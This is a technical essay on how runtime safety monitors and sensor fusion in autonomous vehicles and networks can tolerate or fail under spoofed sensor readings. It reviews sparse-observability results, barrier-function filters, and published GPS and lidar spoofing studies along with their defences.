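A monitor can tolerate a false reading with a valid signature if enough of its other readings are correct. Suppose the car at 60 km/h has two range sensors, and one puts an obstacle at 28 m while the other puts it at 43 m. Ordinary errors are about a metre, so at least one reading must be false, but the monitor cannot determine which from these two alone. If a third sensor also gives 28 m, the monitor can take the median, or middle value, and brake. If the attacker controls only one sensor, the median always equals an honest reading or lies between the two honest ones. But an attacker who controls two sensors can make the readings 28, 43 and 43 m, and the median is then false.

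The monitor could use the shortest reading instead. A single honest sensor can then make the car brake for an obstacle, so the attacker has to corrupt all three to prevent braking. However, one corrupted sensor is enough to stop the car on an empty road.

Both rules are special cases of braking when at least k of the p sensors give a distance under 28.2 m. An attacker must corrupt p − k + 1 sensors to hide an obstacle, since that leaves fewer than k with a short reading, and k sensors to force a stop.

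| Rule for three sensors | Corrupted sensors needed for a missed intervention | Corrupted sensors needed for a forced intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One short reading is enough (minimum) | 3 | 1 |
| Two short readings (median) | 2 | 2 |
| Three short readings (maximum) | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a monitor intervenes when at least k of its p channels report danger. An attacker must corrupt p − k + 1 channels to block an intervention and k channels to force one. These two numbers always add up to p + 1, so changing k only trades one protection for the other. If the attacker can corrupt q channels, the rule prevents missed interventions when k is at most p − q, and forced ones when k is greater than q. Some value of k meets both conditions only if p is greater than 2q, so tolerating one corrupted sensor requires three sensors, and tolerating two requires five. This count assumes that the attacker has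 to corrupt each sensor separately, which is not the case if the sensors share a dependence.

### Sparse observability

Most monitors need more than one quantity, but they can calculate some of them by combining readings over time. For example, two distance readings a tenth of a second apart give the closing speed. Control engineers call a system observable if they can calculate its state from a series of measurements and the known commands. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is the distance and the speed. A distance sensor alone makes the system observable, but a speed sensor alone does not, because the car could have started at any distance.

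The standard model of an attack on such a system has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes from one moment to the next, y is the list of readings, and C describes what each channel measures. The attacker's changes are in e, which is zero for honest channels and can take any value for corrupted ones. Known commands add a term that does not affect the argument.

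Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that a monitor can recover the true state despite q corrupted channels if and only if, for any two different states, more than 2q channels give different readings at some point. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, expressed the same condition as a requirement that the system remain observable after any 2q channels are removed, which they call 2q-sparse observability.

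How many corrupted channels a monitor can tolerate depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a car has two distance sensors and two speed sensors. Distance cannot be recovered from speed alone, so the system is not 2-sparse observable (observable after any two sensors are removed), and the monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel. If an attacker adds a constant 15 m to one distance reading, both distance readings still change at a rate consistent with the speed readings, so the monitor cannot tell which is correct. With a third distance sensor, removing any two channels leaves at least one that measures distance, and the monitor can tolerate one corrupted channel.

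Fawzi and colleagues also proved that for almost all possible values of A and C, the budget reaches its maximum, the largest whole number below p/2. For the car's five channels, that would be two instead of one. But A and C are not random in real machines. For example, a speed sensor does not respond to distance at all.

### Why the number is 2q

Suppose an attacker can corrupt up to q channels, and two states, A and B, give different readings on only 2q channels. If A is the true state, the attacker can change q of those channels to the readings they would have in state B. Half of the 2q channels then match A and half match B, while all the other channels match both. The true state could be A, with the channels that match B corrupted, or B, with the channels that match A corrupted. No calculation can distinguish these explanations, because each requires only q corrupted channels.

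Suppose A is the true state and the attacker can corrupt at most q channels. If A and B differ on more than 2q channels, more than q of those still support A after the attack. B could be the true state only if more than q channels were corrupted, which exceeds the attacker's limit. With four range sensors, two of them corrupted, the readings could be 28, 28, 43 and 43 m, and a fifth sensor would break the tie.

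Detecting an attack takes fewer channels than correcting for it. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, note that a monitor can detect any attack on q channels if the system stays observable after removing any q channels. With range sensors and one corrupted channel, detection takes two sensors and correction takes three.

The 2q result assumes that the attacker corrupts the same channels throughout, which Fawzi and colleagues consider realistic if taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. That fits a hacker who has broken into a sensor's data link, but a roadside attacker with two transmitters could switch between the lidar and the radar from one moment to the next. The median of three range sensors would still work, because it uses one set of readings at a time and only one of them is false, but a calculation that combines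 many sets could fail.

The calculation can also be slow. The obvious method tries every possible set of corrupted channels and checks whether the remaining ones agree. With 8 channels and 3 corrupted, there are 56 sets, but with 40 channels and 10 corrupted, there are about 850 million. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies, which is much faster but works only if the system meets a stricter condition.

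Exact recovery requires measurements without noise (*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, 2015). *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) gives a version of the definition for nonlinear systems, which include most vehicles.

### The condition for a runtime monitor

Al-Eryani applies the 2q result to runtime monitors in a single-author preprint, with tests on a simulated mobile network. Its first theorem concerns a monitor that keeps the system safe against q corrupted channels, whatever the unverified controller does. Such a monitor can exist if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem has four conditions:

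- The measurements contain no noise.
- The monitor and the fallback controller react without delay.
- The monitor switches only after the state has left the trigger set.
- The unverified controller can drive the system into the dangerous state that the attack hides.

If the system is 2q-sparse observable, the monitor can recover the true state, and the usual induction proof for the Simplex design applies. Otherwise, the attacker can make a history in which the system stays inside the trigger set produce the same readings as one in which it leaves the safe set. A monitor that must not interrupt the first history therefore cannot interrupt the second.

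Without the third condition, a monitor could stay safe by switching away from the learned controller at the slightest doubt, or permanently, but the learned controller would then rarely run. The fourth condition can fail in practice. When Al-Eryani simulated six cells with only one or two actuators, the controller could not reach the hidden state, so the attack could not cause harm even though the system was not 2q-sparse observable.

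A second theorem relaxes the requirement because a monitor needs only the quantities in its safety rule. A difference in state that the attacker hides matters only if it changes one of those quantities. The car with two distance and two speed sensors cannot tolerate any corrupted channel if its monitor has to keep it clear of obstacles. If the monitor only has to enforce a speed limit, the car can tolerate one, because all four channels provide information about speed.

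In the simulated network of six cells in a ring, with six handset channels and two counters inside the base station, the budget depends on the rule in the same way:

| What the safety rule covers | Tolerable budget |
|---|---|
| The load of every cell | 1 |
| One cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides | 2 |
| Three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| The total load | 3 |

Al-Eryani also tested 32 networks of different shapes. A rule about total load raised the budget in 78% of them, but never in those where the cells form a one-way chain. A narrower rule also protects less, since the total can be normal while a single cell is overloaded. This theorem does not help the braking monitor, because the monitor's rule needs both distance and speed.

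### Channels outside the attacker's reach

The 2q condition allows the attacker to choose any channels. An attacker who owns handsets can falsify their reports but cannot write to a counter inside the base station. Al-Eryani calculated how much this limit helps by adding different numbers of these counters, as honest channels, to the six handset channels.

| Honest counters | Budget if the attacker can corrupt any channel | Budget if the attacker can corrupt only handset channels |
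|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three counters, the monitor can tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker can corrupt any channel, and all six handset channels if the attacker can reach only the handsets. Load spills over between neighbouring cells, so the monitor can calculate the load of all six cells over time from three counters and ignore the handsets. With two counters, it still needs some handset data, and knowing that the counters are uncorrupted does not increase the number of corrupted channels it can tolerate.

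The budget also depends on where the counters are placed. In one comparison, two adjacent counters gave a budget of two, while two widely separated ones gave a budget of one. Al-Eryani warns that a different network could reverse this, and recommends calculating the best positions instead of spreading the counters out by intuition.

In a car, the obvious candidates for honest channels are sensors that need no outside signal, such as wheel-speed sensors and accelerometers. Tan and colleagues cite attacks even on these, one that falsified the speed readings of an anti-lock braking system and another on inertial sensors. The larger problem is that neither wheel-speed sensors nor accelerometers measure the distance to an obstacle, so they cannot replace lidar and radar, which do measure it but can both be reached by an attacker at the roadside.

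An attacker can partly control some channels, such as an average that the base station calculates correctly from handset reports. Al-Eryani assumes that the attacker can shift these channels by a limited amount, which acts like extra noise. The simulated monitor tolerated a shift of about 0.13 on every handset channel at once, on a scale where 1 means overload. Similarly, if an attacker could shift a range sensor's reading by no more than 1 m, a 1 m buffer would absorb the error.

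A monitor has a budget of zero if the attacker can influence all its inputs, even if it compares them carefully. Al-Eryani tested a scheme that scores five software agents by how well their messages match. Every agent correctly reported what it had received, but the attacker had falsified the measurements consistently. The lowest score during the attack was 0.48, yet the network left the safe set at step 16. The scheme did catch an agent that was simply wrong, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

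### Five monitors under one attack

Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels of the network with a budget of one to show what happens below the threshold. The monitors received the same noise-free readings but used them differently. A state is consistent with the readings if at most q false channels would explain them, and in this simulation more than one state was consistent. The safe set ends at a load deviation of 1.

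| Monitor | Switch to fallback | Largest deviation | Left the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open: acts on one consistent state, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 | Yes, at step 16 |
| Least squares: fits one state to all readings | Step 14 | 0.770 | No |
| Fail-closed: switches when the consistent states disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 | No |
| Set-valued: switches when any consistent state is outside the trigger set | Step 13 | 0.580 | No |
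| Set-valued, but uses outdated states | Step 18 | 18.5 | Yes, at step 16 |

When the system left the safe set, the fail-open monitor's estimate of the deviation was 65 times too small. The fail-closed monitor kept the system in the safe set but stopped the learned controller while the system was still far from danger. The set-valued monitor let the learned controller run eight steps longer. It failed when it used states from the start of its measurement window without calculating how they had changed since.

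For range sensors, the set-valued rule amounts to braking when at least p − q sensors agree on a short distance. With two sensors and a budget of one, this is the minimum rule. With five sensors and a budget of three, braking requires two short readings that agree, so the rule is a little harder to abuse than the minimum rule.

The least-squares monitor, which Al-Eryani calls current practice, also kept the system safe, though it switched a step later than the set-valued one. It mixes true and false readings, so its estimate was too low but still rose. The simulation tested only one attack, and the least-squares monitor offers no guarantee against others. The simulation shows that the set-valued monitor's guarantee held in this case, but not that this monitor performs better in general.

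The guarantee survives noise, but at some point the learned controller can no longer run undisturbed. The true state is always among the consistent ones if the noise stays within a known limit, so the set-valued monitor never stays quiet when it should switch. Whether it also switches without need depends on

γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)

Here v is the noise limit, τ is the deviation at which the monitor switches, and τ₀ is the deviation up to which the learned controller should be able to run undisturbed. The margin γ measures how strongly the least visible dangerous deviation shows up in the remaining channels once the 2q most informative ones are removed. In the simulated network, γ is 0.913 and the gap between τ₀ and τ is 0.1, so v can be at most about 0.046. With more noise, readings from a safe state can also fit a state outside the trigger set, and the monitor switches unnecessarily.

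Designers who estimate A and C from data can overstate the budget. An error of about 0.14% in the estimated network raised the calculated budget from one to three. The hidden differences in the simulated ring depend on its exact symmetry. Small errors break that symmetry, so the test classifies the differences as visible, although any real noise would mask them. Al-Eryani therefore recommends stating the smallest margin that counts as visible.

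The attacker also needs an accurate model. With a 1% error in the model, the false readings no longer fitted perfectly, and the monitor would have detected the attack in 92% of 400 random trials. With a 0.5% error, it would have detected the attack in 76%.

Below the threshold, even with the set-valued monitor, an attacker can still force a switch at any time by pushing the system to the edge of the trigger set along the hidden direction. In the car, one corrupted sensor is enough to do this under the minimum rule. Al-Eryani describes the result as converting a safety failure into a loss of availability. That seems a good trade if the fallback state is harmless, but a much worse one if it is dangerous.

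### What the fallback controller has to measure

Switching to the fallback controller in time helps only if that controller then gives a safe command, and it may need its own measurements to do so. The controller must also be strong enough to counter the attack. When Al-Eryani's simulated attacker created real extra load, which the monitor measured correctly, the fallback controller coped with 2 additional sessions per period but failed at 5.

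The braking car needs very little information. Full braking is the right command whether the obstacle is 20 m or 28 m away, so the fallback controller does not need to measure the distance. It needs wheel speeds only to keep the wheels from locking, and it needs no measurements once the car has stopped. The remaining danger is that traffic behind hits the car.

An aircraft cannot make itself safe by stopping. Its fallback controller has to keep the speed, height and angle within limits throughout the flight, while an attacker can keep falsifying the measurements. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if any controller can stabilise a linear system despite sensor attacks, the system's state can also be estimated despite them. Even a cleverer fallback controller therefore still needs enough honest channels.

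This limits Al-Eryani's claim that the set-valued monitor is safe without any condition on the channels. The proof shows that the monitor switches in time, but it assumes that the fallback controller can recover from there. Suppose an aircraft flying along a valley has readings that fit two positions, one near the left slope and one near the right. The monitor correctly switches. If the fallback controller then turns right, the aircraft avoids the left slope from the first position but hits the right slope from the second. A steep climb might be safe from both positions.

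### One command for every possible state

Several research groups have looked for a command that is safe in every state consistent with the readings. They mostly use control barrier functions. Such a function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A safety filter changes the controller's command as little as possible while making sure that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − r) × h(present state)

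where r is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to the edge and r is 0.05, a machine 4 m from the edge may get at most 20 cm closer in the next step. Unlike a Simplex monitor, the filter does not hand over control. It corrects individual commands.

Clark, Li and Zhang adapted this method to corrupted sensors in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (2020). Their system runs several state estimators in parallel, each ignoring the sensors that one possible attack would affect. Each estimator adds a condition that the command must meet. Zhang, Li and Clark extended the approach to nonlinear systems in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems Under Faults and Attacks*.

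Tan and colleagues studied what happens when the 2q condition fails. They simulated a vehicle that can move in any direction on a plane and must stay within a square and below a speed limit. Its eight sensors measure position and speed along each axis, two sensors for each quantity. The attacker falsified three of them so that their readings matched a second, imaginary vehicle with a different position and speed.

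The filter tried all 56 possible sets of three corrupted sensors and found four states that fitted the readings. Each state required exactly three corrupted sensors, so the filter could not identify the true one. It allowed only commands that would keep all four states inside the limits, and changed the controller's command only when necessary. The real vehicle stayed in the square throughout, although the filter never determined its position.

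The guarantee holds only if all the possible states start inside the safe set and the filter can always find a command that is safe for all of them. In the valley, an attacker could choose a false position for which no such command exists. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar result for nonlinear systems. The filter keeps a system safe if it is 2q-sparse observable, but if it is only q-sparse observable, safety depends on the filter always finding a command, which is generally difficult to check in advance. The Simplex approach avoids this difficulty for cars, because the designer knows beforehand that braking is safe at every distance.

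Tan and colleagues acknowledge that trying every set of sensors may take too long in large systems. Their follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), calculates the condition on the command directly, without first recovering the state. Another approach, *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024), represents the barrier function with a neural network. A monitor that used it would again have a learned component in its trusted base, so somebody would have to verify the network.

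### Recovery from honest sensors

A filter that guards against every possible attack at all times restricts the machine even when nobody is attacking. An alternative, called attack recovery, is to detect an attack first and then respond. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, 2022) uses a barrier function to detect attacks and notes that precautions built in beforehand can make a design overly cautious. It covers attacks on actuators, such as brakes or control surfaces, not sensors.

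Detecting a sensor attack may not be enough to recover from it. If a car's two range sensors disagree, it can brake without knowing which one is wrong. An aircraft whose two height sensors disagree has to keep flying, so it needs a third measurement to decide which height to use.

The fallback controller could instead rely only on sensors that are hard to attack. Tan and colleagues describe earlier work in which a secondary controller uses protected sensors, with a limit on the size of the attacker's changes. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre probably comes close to this design. To roll the wings level and pull up, the aircraft needs its angle, airspeed and acceleration, which onboard gyroscopes, air-pressure sensors and accelerometers can measure without an outside signal. A false position could trigger the manoeuvre needlessly but should not distort it. However, the manoeuvre lasts only seconds.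 If a similar system on an airliner had to fly on for an hour afterwards, it would need a trustworthy position to reach a runway.

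## Comparing sensors in practice: drift, shared dependence and fusion

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they are an obvious check on a satellite-derived position. But their error grows with time, and the comparison has to allow for that.

### The residual test

Most such comparisons use a residual test. The system predicts the next measurement from its last estimate and the vehicle's motion, subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement, and raises an alarm if the difference (the residual) exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car at 60 km/h receives a satellite position every second, and its accelerometers and gyroscopes show that it has moved 16.7 m since the last one. A new position 47 m ahead of the last one gives a residual of about 30 m and fails the test.

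The threshold has to reflect how uncertain both numbers are. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, describe the chi-squared test, a common choice in vehicle navigation. For a single coordinate, it rejects a measurement if

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.84

z is the measurement, x is the prediction, and P and R are the squares of their typical errors. The square root of 3.84 is 1.96, so the test rejects a measurement that differs from the prediction by more than 1.96 times the combined typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it rejects about one genuine measurement in twenty.

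If both typical errors are 3 cm, the limit is about 8 cm. If the prediction's typical error rises to 30 cm, the limit rises to 59 cm. The test therefore becomes looser as the system's own estimate becomes less certain.

### A slow drift inside the tolerance

An inertial unit calculates its position by integrating measured acceleration twice, so a small constant accelerometer error, or bias, grows into a large position error. A bias of b causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With b = 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 0.5 m after 10 s, 18 m after 60 s and 72 m after 120 s. A monitor that compares the satellite position with the inertial one has to accept differences of this size to avoid false alarms.

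An attacker can make the false position drift along the same curve, ½ × 0.01 × t² metres from the true one after t seconds. The error is 5 mm after one second and never leaves the tolerance. Shen and colleagues calculate that a car on a local road leaves the pavement when it is about 0.9 m off its line, a distance this drift reaches in about 13 s. Airliners carry much better inertial units and usually have more room than a car, but their tolerance must also grow, though more slowly.

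A designer could keep the tolerance small by restarting the comparison every 10 s from the latest satellite position and speed. But each restart would adopt the false position and speed as its starting point, much as the simulated train did with its shifted balises. The same attack would pass every 10-second test with a residual of no more than 0.5 m, while the total error grew to 18 m after one minute and 72 m after two.

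Taking the speed from the wheels would stop the false speed from building up in this way, but wheel sensors mainly measure distance along the road. They give little information about the sideways movement that takes a car out of its lane.

### Drifting a fused position

Highly automated cars rarely rely on satellite positions alone. They use sensor fusion, which merges several measurements into one estimate, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the position from inertial data, then moves this prediction towards each new measurement by a fraction P/(P + R) of the difference between them, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. An imprecise measurement therefore has little influence. Many engineers expected fusion to defeat satellite spoofing, and Shen and colleagues tested this on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a driving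 system that Chinese robotaxis used at the time. The software combines satellite positions, inertial data and a lidar position, which comes from matching laser scans to a stored map.

The first result supported the engineers' expectation. The team searched each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recording of real driving for the most damaging false satellite positions. In 76% of the stretches, these moved the fused position by less than 0.9 m. On a synthetic recording without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm. The lidar supplied five positions for every satellite position and quickly corrected the error.

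In 14% of the stretches, though, the error exceeded 2 m. It grew exponentially, and the residual test began to reject the genuine lidar positions. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

A simplified example shows how a take-over can happen. Suppose the lidar has failed to match its map for a while, and the typical error of the filter's prediction has grown to 30 cm. A false satellite position then arrives, 58 cm to one side of the true one, with a stated error of 3 cm. It passes the filter's outlier test, and the filter moves its estimate 57 cm towards it. Because the measurement seemed precise, the filter also reduces its own typical error to 3 cm. When the lidar recovers and delivers the true position with a typical error of 10 cm, the test's limit is only 20 cm, so the filter discards the true position as an outlier. A take-over takes longer in the real software, but the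 team found that take-overs occurred mainly when the filter and the lidar position were unusually uncertain.

An attacker cannot create these periods but can exploit them. On recordings from six drives, with two minutes for each attempt, the attack shifted the estimated position far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Random false positions succeeded in 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts on the Apollo recording. As with the yacht in the Mediterranean, the vehicle would move in the direction opposite to the shift. Apollo's obstacle detection would not prevent this, because the system relied on localisation alone to notice that it had left its lane.

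These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve on a real road. They are for the best attack settings for each recording, but settings chosen in advance from other recordings succeeded in 84% and 81% of attempts. The team did not attack a real car. It also assumed that the false positions would be accurate to about 6 cm, and when it tripled this error on the Apollo recording, the success rates fell to 84% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues write in their 2025 review that real satellite spoofing is often accurate only to metres. Errors of that size would often fail the residual test.

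Five years after the Apollo study, there was still little evidence on how well fusion resists attack. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues list, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion.

Shen and colleagues suggested checking the fused position against a camera that detects lane lines. That check would raise false alarms when the car changes lanes on purpose or the lines are worn, and attackers can mislead the camera too. Even a perfect alarm would leave the car without a usable position, so it could not find the hard shoulder and might stop in a motorway lane.

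### Instruments that share a signal

A residual test fails if the attacker's signal also shifts the prediction. This can happen because instruments that look separate often share a source, which a list of the onboard sensors does not show.

A second GPS receiver on an aircraft, such as the one on the Embraer that crashed near Aktau, protects against a broken receiver but not against interference that reaches both antennas.

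Some aircraft also use satellite data to correct their inertial position, which removes the slow drift in normal operation. But a spoofed position that drifts by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres looks the same as an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², so the software may adjust for a bias that doesn't exist. If the spoofing stops after a minute and the satellite signal stays unavailable, the inertial position continues along the false curve, and the error grows from 18 m to 72 m over the next minute. This may be one reason the FAA warns that the effects of spoofing can continue after it ends, although a receiver that is slow to recover would produce the same symptom.

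Sensors in cars can also depend on one another. A lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to complete a scan, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m. The software therefore shifts each point to allow for the car's motion, and some systems get that motion from the satellite receiver. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that uses false satellite positions to distort the lidar scan through this correction, without sending any light to the lidar. They doubt that it is practical, because it uses the victim's own lidar data to calculate the false positions. But the lidar scan in these systems still depends on the satellite receiver, even if nobody can yet exploit that precisely.

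Inertial sensors can also be a shared source of error. Sound at the right frequency makes their tiny moving parts vibrate, so they register motion that has not happened. Many cameras use these sensors to stabilise the image, and Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which sound blurred the picture and made object detection fail. If a car compares its camera with its inertial unit, one loudspeaker could therefore cause errors in both. The attacker has to be close and aim well, and background noise and the sensor's mounting can spoil the effect. Some drone controllers carry several inertial units that resonate at different frequencies, so that one tone does not affect them all equally.

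Time is easier to overlook than position because lists of measurements rarely include it. If the lidar takes its time stamps from the satellite receiver and the camera uses its own clock, a false time signal that shifts the lidar's clock by 0.1 s pairs each image with a scan taken 1.7 m further along the road, for a car moving at 17 m/s. The monitor in Certified Control rejects old lidar points, so a large enough shift in only one of the two clocks would make it reject every certificate and stop the car.

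When a satellite receiver corrects an inertial unit and adjusts a lidar's scans, the three sensors do not count as separate channels in the 2q result, because one false signal can reach all of them. A designer would have to trace each measurement back to its sources before counting channels.

### A false object in line with a real one

A camera and a lidar work on different principles, and many cars compare their results. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the lidar scan, the camera may still detect them. If the attacker adds a false wall to the scan of an empty road, the camera shows only the road.

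Comparing a camera with a lidar is a weak check on distance, because a single camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, and a lidar spoofer can change the distance. If a real car is 60 m ahead and a spoofer adds false points 20 m ahead in the same direction, both sensors detect an object in that direction, and the monitor brakes. If a stationary car is 28 m ahead and the spoofer moves its points to 45 m, both sensors still detect a car in that direction, and the monitor raises no alarm.

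Hallyburton and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in sensor fusion in 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hallyburton's team altered only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that the false lidar evidence dominated the fused result.

A designer could also compare the object's apparent size with the lidar distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide and 28 m away appears 64 pixels wide. But cars are about 1.6 to 2 m wide, so the image only narrows the distance to between 25 and 31 m. An attacker who lengthened the lidar distance by 3 m would pass the test, and the attacked car, travelling at 60 km/h, would hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h. That is much better than a collision at full speed, but the test works only if software correctly recognises the object as a car, which usually requires a neural network.

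Attackers can also mislead a camera and a lidar with one physical object. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Cao and others on an object shaped so that the neural networks processing the camera and lidar data both miss it. A monitor that reads raw lidar points should be less vulnerable, because the object still returns echoes unless its surfaces deflect the pulses away.

### Moving a robot on its lidar map

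A lidar that supplies a vehicle's position can also be attacked. The software uses scan matching, which finds the position and heading at which a new scan best lines up with earlier scans or a stored map. Scan matching usually tolerates a partly blocked view, because walls and poles on the other sides still fix the position. In open areas, however, most of the useful features may lie within the roughly 80 degrees that a single spoofing device can cover.

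In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked a moving ground vehicle in such places. They either removed genuine points or added a false wall, and measured how far the calculated path strayed from the path without an attack.

| Localisation program | Points removed | False points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

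The abstract gives an error above 4.2 m for all three programs, but only when the attack removed points. Even the smallest error is large compared with the 0.29 m that brings a car to the lane line on a local road, or the 0.74 m on a motorway. However, the vehicle used no inertial or satellite data, and the team limited the lidar's range to 50 m, which probably made the attack easier.

The 2026 follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof*, dealt with places with many features on all sides. Nagata and colleagues shaped the false surfaces to pull the match in one direction and moved them back and forth so that the software kept pairing the wrong points. In simulation, this caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, against 22.8% for a stationary false wall. In an indoor experiment with real equipment, the rate was close to 100%, but that figure comes from running the software 100 times on recorded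 data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. The attack needs a lidar with a predictable scan, and randomised firing or pulse fingerprinting may defeat it.

Two of the three programs in the 2026 study fused lidar with inertial data, and the attack succeeded against both. One likely explanation is that fusion hides disagreement between the sensors. The software adjusts the position, and often the assumed inertial errors, until all the data fit as closely as possible, and the thousands of false points in a scan can outweigh the inertial data in that fit.

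The defence in the same paper calculates the vehicle's motion from inertial and wheel sensors alone and compares the speed and direction with those from the lidar. If a weighted sum of the differences exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the lidar position and continues on inertial data, then restarts the lidar software after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors due to spoofing. Both programs already had the inertial data, so the defence seems to work because it compares the two sources separately.

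A car can reasonably continue on inertial data during a short attack. If a roadside device can reach cars along 100 m of road, a car at 60 km/h crosses that stretch in 6 s. An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² adds only 18 cm of position error in that time, provided the speed and heading were correct at the start.

The detection figures are less reassuring for a monitor that runs all day. If they count individual checks, and a tenth of the simulated checks took place during an attack, they would imply about one false alarm per 220 attack-free checks, or one every 22 seconds at ten checks a second. The paper's figures are not enough to determine the actual rate.

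Nagata and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold. If the check allowed a speed difference of 0.1 m/s, the false position could move 6 m in a minute. Scan matching may be too erratic for an attacker to control the error that finely, especially from a single roadside position, but an experiment would be needed to show this.

### When a neural network does the checking

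A jammed lidar scan looks like noise, and ordinary filters cannot restore the objects in it. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) worked from the raw light signal that the lidar records before it picks out the strongest pulse. Many modern lidars measure in several directions at once. The jammer's light spreads over the whole sensor, so its pulses appear in all the receivers at the same moments. Genuine echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances.

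Given this regularity, a program could average the signals from the simultaneous receivers and subtract the average, which should leave the genuine echoes. On synthetic attacks based on a public driving dataset, this restored at most 38% of the points to within 0.5 m of their true distance. The subtraction did not remove every false pulse and also weakened the genuine ones. A neural network that learned to identify the jammer's pulses restored between 83% and 87% when several receivers measured at once.

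The team then tested the network, which had trained only on synthetic data, on a real lidar under attack. Combined with a standard object detector, it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% while driving at up to about 30 km/h. This is a large improvement, since the detector found almost nothing without the network, but the system still missed more than a quarter of the vehicles on the road.

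A monitor that used the restored scan would have this network in its trusted base. The network's accuracy also depended on its training data. When tested on a newer dataset, it restored 59% of the points after training on an older dataset and 86% after training on the newer one. Yoshida and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the network relies on artefacts of their simulated attacks. Their tests on a real lidar reduce that concern for the jamming method tested, but an attacker could use a different one.

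Alternatively, the unverified controller could use the network, while the monitor checks only what a simple program can. The network would mark the pulses it attributes to the jammer, and the monitor would confirm that each one appeared in all the receivers at the same moment. A truck's flat rear could return echoes to several neighbouring receivers almost together, but not to all 96 that measured simultaneously in the tested lidar. The monitor would also have to find any false pulses that the network missed. The poor result of simple averaging suggests that this would be difficult without a learned component.

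The network could also be used only to detect jamming, so that the car slows down when jamming is found. If the network missed the jamming, the monitor would perform no worse than it would without the network, as long as the monitor's own rule for missing echoes still applied.

### What an attacker must control

The table ranks the main cross-checks by how hard it is for an attacker to pass them while hiding a danger, starting with the easiest. The order of the middle rows is a judgement, because nobody has tested all these checks on the same vehicle.

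| Cross-check | What the attacker must control | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites against each other | The satellite signals, from one transmitter | The false signals must agree |
| Satellite position against inertial data that it corrects | The same signals | The position must drift slowly |
| Lidar against one camera | Lidar distances | The false points must lie in the direction of a real object |
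| Satellite position inside a fused estimate | The satellite position, to within centimetres | The estimate must be uncertain at the time |
| Lidar position against separate inertial and wheel data | The lidar scan, with fine control over the resulting speed and heading | The error can grow only slowly |
| Lidar distance against radar distance | Light and radio signals together, with matching distances | Both attacks must work at the same moment |

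The separate inertial check ranks above the fused estimate because a weak moment does not disable it. Its tolerance grows, but the system never discards the genuine inertial data as an outlier. The combination of lidar and radar comes last because it is the only one in the table that requires two kinds of signal, and because both sensors measure the distance that the braking monitor needs. For example, a mirror might deceive the lidar while the radar still detects the obstacle.

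These rankings apply only to missed interventions. To force an intervention, an attacker has to make a check fail, and one false signal is enough to do that in any row of the table.

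## Does trusting simple sensors move the weak point to the signal?

Even a monitor that compares several sensors still depends on their signals. A critic could therefore argue that simple sensors have only moved the vehicle's weak point:

1. Engineers can verify the monitor's processing.
2. The proof that the monitor keeps the vehicle safe assumes truthful measurements.
3. Outsiders can falsify those measurements at a cost they can bear.
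4. The false measurements survive the system's checks.
5. Therefore the weak point is now the signal.

### Premise 1: engineers can verify the processing

The best support is the proof behind the lidar detector in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. The detector works up each column of lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 on an upright obstacle. The detector reports an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more and the detector cannot miss the obstacle.

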